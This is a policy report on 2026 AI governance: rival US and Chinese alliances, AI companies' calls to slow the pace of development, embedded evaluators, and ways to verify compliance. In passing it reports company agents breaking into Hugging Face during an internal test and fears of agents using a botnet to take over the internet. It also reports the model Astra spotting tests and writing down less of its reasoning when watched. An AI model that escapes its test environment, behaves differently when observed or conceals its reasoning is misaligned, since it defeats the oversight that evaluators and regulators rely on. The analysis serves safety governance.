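The free-riding problem also arises here and explains much of the two groups' appeal. A shipment of chips benefits the country that receives it, while a careful test of a frontier model mostly benefits people in other countries whom the model might have harmed. A finance minister can also measure what a new data centre adds to the economy, but not the accidents that testing prevented.

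Safety duties also offer little to a state with no frontier developer to restrain, whereas it can use training, chips and cheap models within a year or two. China and the United States have hardly pressed for such duties either. Just Security compared the AI plans that both countries published in July 2025 and concluded that each treated safety as a legitimate but secondary concern, to be managed without holding back development.

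Members of the clubs may still care about safety. Seven of the ten members of the network of government testing institutes are also in Pax Silica, and Kenya, also a network member, signed the WAICO agreement. These governments have done their safety work through the network and turned to the clubs for other purposes.

### The hold on Fable 5

When India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of it, promised an end to "weaponised dependency", in which one country uses another's reliance on it as a weapon (Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026)). In June, the month of the Washington summit, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories have since been seeking reassurance about their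 access to American frontier models. Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, argued in a separate Brookings article that the order had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

The hold was more alarming than an ordinary restriction on chips. If Washington stops a chip shipment, a country can still use the chips it has, and the delay affects what it can build next, but a model that runs in an American data centre can become unavailable overnight. A tax office that used such a model to answer the public's questions would have no copy to fall back on, and in June it would not have known that the hold would last only 18 days. US allies were not exempt, because the order applied everywhere.

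A government needs to be able to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous, so it would be unwise for allies to seek, or Washington to give, a promise never to withdraw one. Allies could more sensibly ask for advance notice where possible, and for an older model to stay available to existing customers while officials examine the new one. They could also ask for the evidence behind a withdrawal order. To judge that evidence, they would need test methods that both sides accept, so a guarantee of access might give governments a practical reason to care about common safety tests.

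### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It has about 20 million people, large mineral reserves and no frontier AI developer, and it borders China and Russia. According to a government notice quoted by Mail.ru (2026), Kazakhstan wanted WAICO to provide a place to exchange good practice, help it build AI capacity and narrow the technology gap. At the Shanghai conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership.

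The comparison of costs and benefits below is partly a judgement, since neither group has done much yet.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A treaty, once Kazakhstan has ratified it | A non-binding declaration |
| Likely benefits | Training, joint projects, a say in the Council | Investment in minerals, better prospects of buying American chips and models |
| Likely costs | Annual contributions, possible pressure to adopt Chinese-led standards | Possible pressure to follow American export controls |
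| What remains uncertain | Whether China will provide anything it doesn't already give away | Whether Washington will guarantee supplies |

Each makes sense for Kazakhstan on its own. Joining WAICO is a small commitment, and a country has to take part to influence its standards. Pax Silica imposes no legal duties, and a 2025 American plan gave priority in AI exports to countries that join what it called America's AI alliance and align their export controls with Washington's. Signing helps show willingness to do this, but does not guarantee priority.

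The WAICO agreement, as Magliveras describes it, does not prevent a member from also joining an American group, and Washington evidently knew about Kazakhstan's ties with Beijing when it accepted the country. For software, the two memberships are easy to combine. A Kazakh ministry could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers for routine work and pay for an American model for harder tasks. Some companies already use both kinds of model this way, according to Tanner and colleagues.

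Kazakhstan might have to choose between the United States and China over hardware. Suppose it builds a large data centre with American chips and wants to rent much of it to a Chinese company. Under the November rule on remote access, the exporter would need a licence, and Washington could refuse. Kazakhstan would then have to give up either the customer or the chips, regardless of which agreements it had signed. It could build two smaller centres with separate suppliers, but that would cost more.

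Not every state can join both. Washington is unlikely to invite Iran, and a close American ally that joined WAICO might have its next chip order delayed. Joining both works best for countries that the US and China both want to win over, and only while neither makes them choose.

### Could the clubs carry safety standards?

Neither club has adopted safety standards so far, but they could later adopt conflicting ones. WAICO's tasks include aligning its members' rules and technical standards, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* asks whether members with little technology of their own will end up adopting Chinese-led ones. Russia also wants to promote its own models and rules within WAICO. Participants in the July discussion thought that the United States and China might set different standards for AI agents, which would be especially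 troublesome because agents act across borders. A company whose agent had passed one side's test for staying within its permissions might need to have it tested again before selling it to the other side's customers.

Governments also define safe AI differently. A 2026 Russian law requires models to respect "traditional spiritual and moral values", while the 2025 American plan would use federal purchasing to act against "ideological bias" in models. No common standard could satisfy all these demands. But they have no bearing on technical tests of whether a model helps a beginner make a nerve agent or whether an AI agent escapes from its test environment. If WAICO kept such tests separate from rules on political content, non-members could use the tests too.

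There is some interest in China in wider testing. At a UN telecommunications summit in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, called on organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods and resources. WAICO could extend this pooling to countries that have no testers. The Council can also set up working groups and admit observers, so it could invite an institute from a non-member country without asking that country to join.

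Pax Silica has better means of enforcing a standard, because its members control most of the equipment for making advanced chips. They could sell the largest quantities of chips only to data centres whose operators accept safety tests and report incidents. This would work rather like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which made it costly to stay outside. The platform for tracking chips might also help with verification, since inspectors need to know where the chips went to identify where frontier training could take place. But its present purpose is only to speed up deliveries, and buyers who agreed to tracking in return for faster customs might object to its use for inspections.

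The obstacle is more political than technical. The American administration opposes strict regulation, and any safety condition it set for foreign data centres would look like another way to keep an American lead unless it also applied to American companies. China could attach safety conditions to the training and finance it offers through WAICO, but not to a model that anyone can download. For now, the clubs are more likely to spread existing standards than to write demanding ones of their own.

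### What middle powers could do together

Other countries do not have to rely on either the Chinese or the US-led club. Miailhe argues in The Korea Times that they should pool their computing budgets, public research institutions and technical experts. Some call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of machines that none would build alone. Together, these countries could train models with safety built in and would have more standing to help check other countries' systems.

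The proposal combines two projects, and the first, a joint frontier model, would be very hard to build, much harder than the second. Countries other than the United States and China together have about a tenth of the computing power of the largest known AI supercomputers, and companies already use much of that. The partners would also have to agree on where to put the machines and who may use the model. Success could also make matters worse, because a third competitor near the front might add to the pressure to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually make a race more dangerous.

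Testing other people's models takes far less computing power than training one. A joint institute could hire specialists whom no single member could afford, keep them at work between summits and test in languages that American and Chinese developers neglect. It would still need access to unreleased models, and pooling would help most with getting it. Kazakhstan alone could not persuade Anthropic to open a model to its testers. Few developers would want to lose the combined market of the EU, Japan, India and South Korea, which could ask for early access and notice before a shutdown in the same negotiation.

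Middle powers inside the clubs can also act together. If all 38 signatories joined WAICO and voted, 13 of them could block a standard they disliked. Middle powers have no votes in Pax Silica, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have technology that Washington needs. So far, middle powers have used neither kind of influence for safety. They would probably find it easier to start by seeking guarantees of access, which their voters already have reason to want, and to ask for common tests in the same deal.

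## AI companies' calls for a joint slowdown and their attempts to check one another

Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica limits what frontier developers do. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of those developers asked governments to prepare ways to impose such limits, and in September several of the developers' chief executives backed a slowdown. Since then, the companies have done more to let outsiders monitor them than to slow down.

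### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

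The signatories believe that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately set the pace of automated research. They did not ask for a pause (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), so people who thought nobody needed to slow down yet could still sign, which probably helps explain why so many did. Anthropic had gone further on 4 June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

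OpenAI also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter organised by Microsoft and dated 24 July. The 235 companies that signed it include Nvidia and Amazon. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to prevent American restrictions on open-weight models. A company can consistently support both letters, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so more such releases would make the pace of AI harder to control.

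### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents more capable than OpenAI's but no better aligned could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this. He acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

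By pacing he means that developers should take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders should confirm it. This would not require training to stop. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then had little ability to act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models do go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He therefore thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk.

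Amodei does not expect one company acting alone to provide that year or two. If Anthropic stopped for a year, its rivals would take its customers and continue, and the frontier would move almost as fast. He wants developers to slow together so that none loses its commercial position and the United States keeps its lead. He considers regulating every American frontier company the most effective method, because regulation also binds companies that would not cooperate.

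Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that in this plan Anthropic promised to let others watch it, but not to slow down by itself. That was a fair criticism in September. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay shows that a company can act alone, although six weeks is far short of a year.

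### From evaluators to speed limits

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. In the first, every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could see how a company trains its models as well as test the finished ones. He thinks nobody could verify a promise to slow down without them.

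Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. One possible limit is a capability threshold, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes as a checkpoint where a model with a given ability must carry a given certificate. For example, a developer could move as fast as it liked until its model could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, and would then have to show that its safeguards worked before going further. The alternative is to limit inputs such as compute, though Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around such limits. Thresholds target the danger more directly, but they depend on tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as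 a goal (ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*).

In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside tests and audits, and evaluators inside each company. It would also keep AI from taking over its own development entirely and set a pace for the frontier as a whole. According to Hot Air's hostile commentary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. Covering the stages before release is important because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, to which a law covering only releases would not have applied. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

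The last step of the September plan is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow, and he compares such a limit to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

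### Must America wait for China?

While these talks go on, Amodei wants to keep China behind. He supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against the theft and distillation of American models. He argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits.

Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, objects that this asks the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. He applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a trailing state may race while the leader pauses. In that model, the trailing state stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and taking away its chips does not change what it fears. By Sinha's count, Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and only one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. The objection is a good one, because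 chip controls may delay China but do nothing to persuade its leaders that the danger is real.

An American slowdown may also depend less on China than Amodei assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. They learn from American models' answers, from published techniques and from methods that others have already shown to work, so they would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. On this analysis, limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and delaying releases might not shrink it at all. The United States could then regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. That is more plausible for a delay of a few months than for the year or two that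 Amodei would like, which is longer than the present lead.

### Who agreed

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and would admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also in favour, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had come out against slowing two days earlier (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle. The supporters' agreement committed them to little, since, as Sinha notes, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed pacing without naming a rate.

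Chinese developers appear to have carried on. The ModelTalk panel described Zhipu and Moonshot, two of the leading ones, as still "turning the crank". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep an American monopoly. Chinese companies seem to have little reason to respond differently, since Amodei offered them no part in setting the limits and the controls he supports would make their chips scarcer.

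Trump rejected a slowdown, saying it would let China get ahead. But in late September he and leading AI executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not specify how to carry out the evaluations, so the companies and their evaluators had to decide that themselves.

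### Testing a rival's models

OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and each published the weaknesses it found. A rival is in some ways an ideal tester because it has the skills, knows the usual shortcuts and has no reason to overlook flaws. But it also has a commercial interest in finding bad results, so readers need to see how the tests were done as well as what they found.

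Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with their lawyers on a legally binding version of their arrangement to test each other's AI models. The Information revealed the talks in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Each company would have accessed the other's commercially available models through the API that paying customers' software uses, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* adds that both companies declined to comment, and that a person who knew of the talks was unsure whether they had completed the deal before the break-in at Hugging Face.

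Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as still under way on 22 September. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported, citing a summary, that the companies had abandoned the deal. The summary listed the reasons as unknown.

Ehsan suggests two likely reasons. One is distillation, since a tester collects the kind of answers it could use to train a cheaper imitation. This seems the weaker explanation, because the deal covered models that any customer could already query and barred each side from keeping the data. The second reason, liability, is more convincing. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company sells it anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. Musk, who suggested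 in September that competitors review each other's models before release, said the liability "would be enormous". A company that takes part acquires a written record of warnings that competitors avoid by staying out, so a legal duty on all of them to take part would be more stable than a private contract.

Even a completed deal would not have covered unreleased models, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Evaluators inside the company can examine such models.

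### Guests with company laptops

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive details, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In private negotiations, both companies then asked for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and the company said that the description did not fit all its discussions.

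The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But to judge the risk, an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model.

Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI set out its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The table draws on both documents and on what the companies told Reuters.

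| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR; also Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's for METR, less for others | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Power over reports | Narrow redactions but no veto over METR; comment on and approval of new evaluators' reports | Redaction of confidential information; requests to delay publication |

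These terms are much better than those the companies reportedly wanted in early October. The weakest point in Anthropic's terms is its right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, since a newcomer may be the most willing to ask awkward questions. The main weakness in OpenAI's terms is delay, because a warning published a month after a model's release does little to help anyone deciding whether to rely on the model. OpenAI does let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, so readers will at least know when something large is missing.

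Both companies also choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to officials who work inside banks, but Sinha points out that bank examiners work for the banking supervisor, not the bank. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, says METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

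The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in suggests that evaluators do face this pressure but can resist some of it. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six because their researchers noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. After OpenAI commented on their report, they changed its structure, emphasis and tone. They stood by the findings, but said that the risk of deterring other companies from inviting investigators had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. More than 200 researchers have since signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

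### Why lawyers worry about a slowdown

American competition law lets a company slow down alone, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement to restrict output much as they treat price-fixing, and lawyers have warned that a joint slowdown could count as such an agreement (InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026)). Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association justify its ban on competitive bidding on grounds of public safety.

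In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors have certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He gave no details and thought no waiver was necessary.

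On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want an injunction and three times their losses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

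Public agreement with an essay seems to be weak evidence of a conspiracy, particularly when nobody named a rate or a date. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because executives now know that a friendly post may appear in a complaint. The companies also face contradictory demands. Two weeks before the lawsuit, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

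Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Altman is probably right that companies can already exchange test methods or warn each other about a dangerous agent, since doing so does not restrict what anyone sells. An agreement not to train models above a certain size until 2028 would leave customers with worse products for a while, so Amodei is right that companies would need legal protection to make one.

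Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption only for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' advice in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may do. Guidance would suit the exchange of warnings and tests, where the main problem is uncertainty, but it could not make a cartel lawful. The simplest way to limit pace is for Congress to set the limits, since companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement with each other. Amodei's move from a waiver in September to legislation in November fits this reasoning.

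### The cost of going first

Until there is such a law, each company has strong reasons to keep going. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that each week a company holds a model back, its rivals can win its customers, investors and best researchers. In 2025 OpenAI accounted for this pressure in its safety framework, which lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

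After finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers reported that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. The pause was expensive, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it, but it gave the company more time without changing the decision to release.

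Anthropic has reasons to hurry. It sold shares to the public in November at a valuation that Hot Air puts at about $1.5 trillion, and its new investors presumably expect rapid growth. A common limit would hurt each company less than stopping alone, because its American rivals would have to stop too. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese companies either. A chief executive can therefore race while asking for a rule against racing without being hypocritical. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this behavior, although an executive who never wanted the rule could offer the same explanation.

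### Whom would the rules protect?

Critics suspect that the leading AI companies want rules that keep them ahead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argues that calls for stricter safety could let the top laboratories write the standards for everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same charge more bluntly and adds that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. On this view, a checkpoint regime would freeze the ranking of companies as of the day the rules took effect.

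This argument has some merit, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI already have contracts with the evaluators. But a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed people who had never bought anything from OpenAI, so customers could not have prevented the harm by choosing another company. Sacks replies that the two leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down and that liability already gives them a reason to be careful. Liability helps, but courts award damages only after the harm is done.

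Sinha also sees the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March as evidence against the theory that the company has captured its regulators. The blacklisting shows that Anthropic had little influence over one department at the time, not that it would refuse influence over a future regulator. It is better to judge the rules by their design than by the motives of those who ask for them. Anthropic would find it harder to use an evaluator against a competitor if the government appointed and paid that evaluator than if it came from Anthropic's own list. The five principles partly provide for this, because government agencies or testers they license would carry out the mandatory tests.

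Others criticise Amodei for asking too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can set a good example, and that the example is still woefully inadequate. The longest delay Anthropic has reported lasted only weeks, which supports at least part of this criticism.

Some insiders have concluded that they should not work at frontier AI companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said the industry was gambling with people's lives. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

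An argument in Amodei's November essay supports Bengio's advice, though Amodei did not intend it to. He writes that when a few recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. If companies care that much about why people join, they should also care why people leave. But departures would leave fewer cautious people to notice the next warning. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of its agents' escape in May, weeks before any outsider could have. Leaving probably does the most good when people explain their reasons publicly, and the least when they were the only ones watching a dangerous test.

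## A proposal for inspectors inside each other's AI companies

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot find out what a Chinese developer is doing. David Sacks thinks nobody can. In the Cold War the United States could check what the Soviet Union did with its missiles, but with China and AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify", he said in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Others around Trump fear that China would promise restraint, break the promise and use the time to overtake, as Kelly and Feng (2026) report in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*

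Sacks once sounded more confident about verification. As the White House's AI czar, he played down chip smuggling by pointing out that AI chips sit in racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons. "It's very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be," he said, as quoted in TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*. Both remarks can be true, because inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing.

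Verification therefore involves two tasks, treated separately in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. One is to confirm that companies use their declared computing power as they say they do. The other is to confirm that nobody is secretly using thousands of chips for several months. Most university research would fall below that threshold.

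Success at both tasks would matter most in a case like the payoff example where each side loses 40 in a disaster, because each side would then hold back if it were sure the other would too.

### What inspectors could check

On 5 August 2026, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed a low-tech answer to objections like Sacks's. Under "whole-lab inspection", described in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026), China would send inspectors to American frontier AI companies, and the United States would send inspectors to Chinese ones.

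The inspectors would work in the offices and data centres, where they could question staff. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and compute records. Much of this material already exists, since most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. An inspector could begin with the jobs that use the most compute, ask what each is for and compare the answer with the code. AI agents could search the rest for anything that deserves a closer look.

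The proposal goes well beyond what either country has now. Anthropic chose METR, but under the proposal it could not choose or dismiss an inspector from Beijing. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators may examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but that no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a Chinese laboratory.

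How much the inspectors could confirm would depend on the rule. The last column below is this report's judgement, and Choussat and Khoja are more optimistic about some rows.

| Limit | What inspectors would examine | How well they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Job and compute records | Well, at sites they know about |
| AI agents may not start training runs or approve releases | Job requests and approvals | Well |
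| AI agents may work alone only for a set time | Agents' logs | Well |
| Further training only for approved purposes | Training data and code | Fairly well |
| No large gain in a model's abilities | Test scores before and after training | Less well, since models can recognise tests |
| No research into better training methods | Messages and interviews | Poorly |

The rule about approved purposes would cause the most arguments. Choussat and Khoja would allow further training that makes a model harder to misuse, and training in a few useful fields such as formally verified code, which is software mathematically proven to work as intended. But a model that learns to write such code probably becomes better at programming in general, a skill that automated AI research needs. Two inspectors could read the same training data and disagree about whether the rule allowed it.

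Baker and colleagues add that a rule can be easy to check and still fail to reduce the danger. For instance, inspectors could confirm that no training run exceeded a size limit while developers made smaller models just as capable.

Inspectors would learn almost nothing about what the machines are computing by walking round a data centre, so most of the evidence would be the company's own records. Baker and colleagues therefore propose combining several independent kinds of evidence. Of these, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need the least preparation, but their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are, which nobody can measure in advance.

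### Finding projects that nobody declared

Inspectors at the leading companies would miss most of the world's AI chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, explains that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, although the leading companies may take a much larger share within a few years. An agreement would therefore also have to cover cloud companies and other large owners of chips.

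The usual proposal is to account for the chips. Chip makers would hand over records of how many they had made and who had bought them. Owners would declare how many chips they had and where. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. 4o4 AI's *Summary* of a paper by Scher and Thiergart compares this procedure to the START nuclear treaty. If the factories had made a million chips and the owners could account for 950,000, including broken and scrapped ones, inspectors would have to look for the other 50,000.

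Satellite images and electricity use provide a second check. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, gives off heat that satellites can detect. Outsiders can already estimate a good deal without permission. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Smaller sites are harder to pick out, so the accounts would have to rely more on factory records for them.

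Choussat and Khoja are confident about those records because a few suppliers dominate the industry. That is a good reason to trust the records for Nvidia's chips, but a weaker one for China's own. The Horinger site uses Huawei chips, so Beijing would have to open the records of Chinese factories too. Chips sold before the accounting began would also take longer to trace.

### Twenty thousand missing chips

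Suppose the accounts leave 20,000 chips unexplained. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in training it might achieve 40% of that. Together these chips would do 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a secret training run of that length would use about 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate as of July 2026. The secret run would be about a seventh as large. The same chips would need two years to match Grok 4, and matching it in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the secret project would be about 15 months behind Grok 4.

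The secret run would probably be further behind the best models of late 2026, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the trend continued for another year, the largest run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the secret run would be 3% of that size. Outsiders cannot be sure that it did, because companies now publish so little about training.

Chip accounting therefore doesn't have to be perfect to support a limit at the frontier. It could miss 20,000 chips without letting a cheat catch up, but not 200,000. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises a plan for joint American and Chinese regulation, published in July by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would track 98.5% of chips. Even that would leave 15,000 chips untracked for every million in the world, and the world has many millions. How safe that is depends on whether the missing chips are in one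 place or scattered among thousands of owners.

The secret run would use seven times the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so inspectors will be able to tolerate fewer missing chips each year. If owners reported their chips only once a year, the run could finish before anyone noticed that chips were missing.

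### Proof without disclosure

Many researchers would prefer to rely less on people reading a rival's messages. Lawfare describes a cryptographic alternative in general terms. A company runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other side receives the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data, but never sees the data itself. A government could learn that a model had passed a safety test without receiving a copy of the model.

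A small version of this has already worked. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's parameters. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that both parties approved the code before the encrypted questions and the model entered a protected part of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This is an advance in testing a model that a company has declared, but Google took part willingly, and the test couldn't show what Google's other machines were doing.

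Methods for checking a whole data centre are less advanced. One is recomputation, in which an auditor repeats a sample of the recorded work and checks that the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot of this method on a single rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team looks for weaknesses in such methods and publishes its failures as well as its successes. These experiments are sensible, but a rack is a tiny part of a frontier data centre.

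A zero-knowledge proof would be more elegant, because it shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But such proofs are impractical for training frontier models, according to recent analyses reported in *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang.

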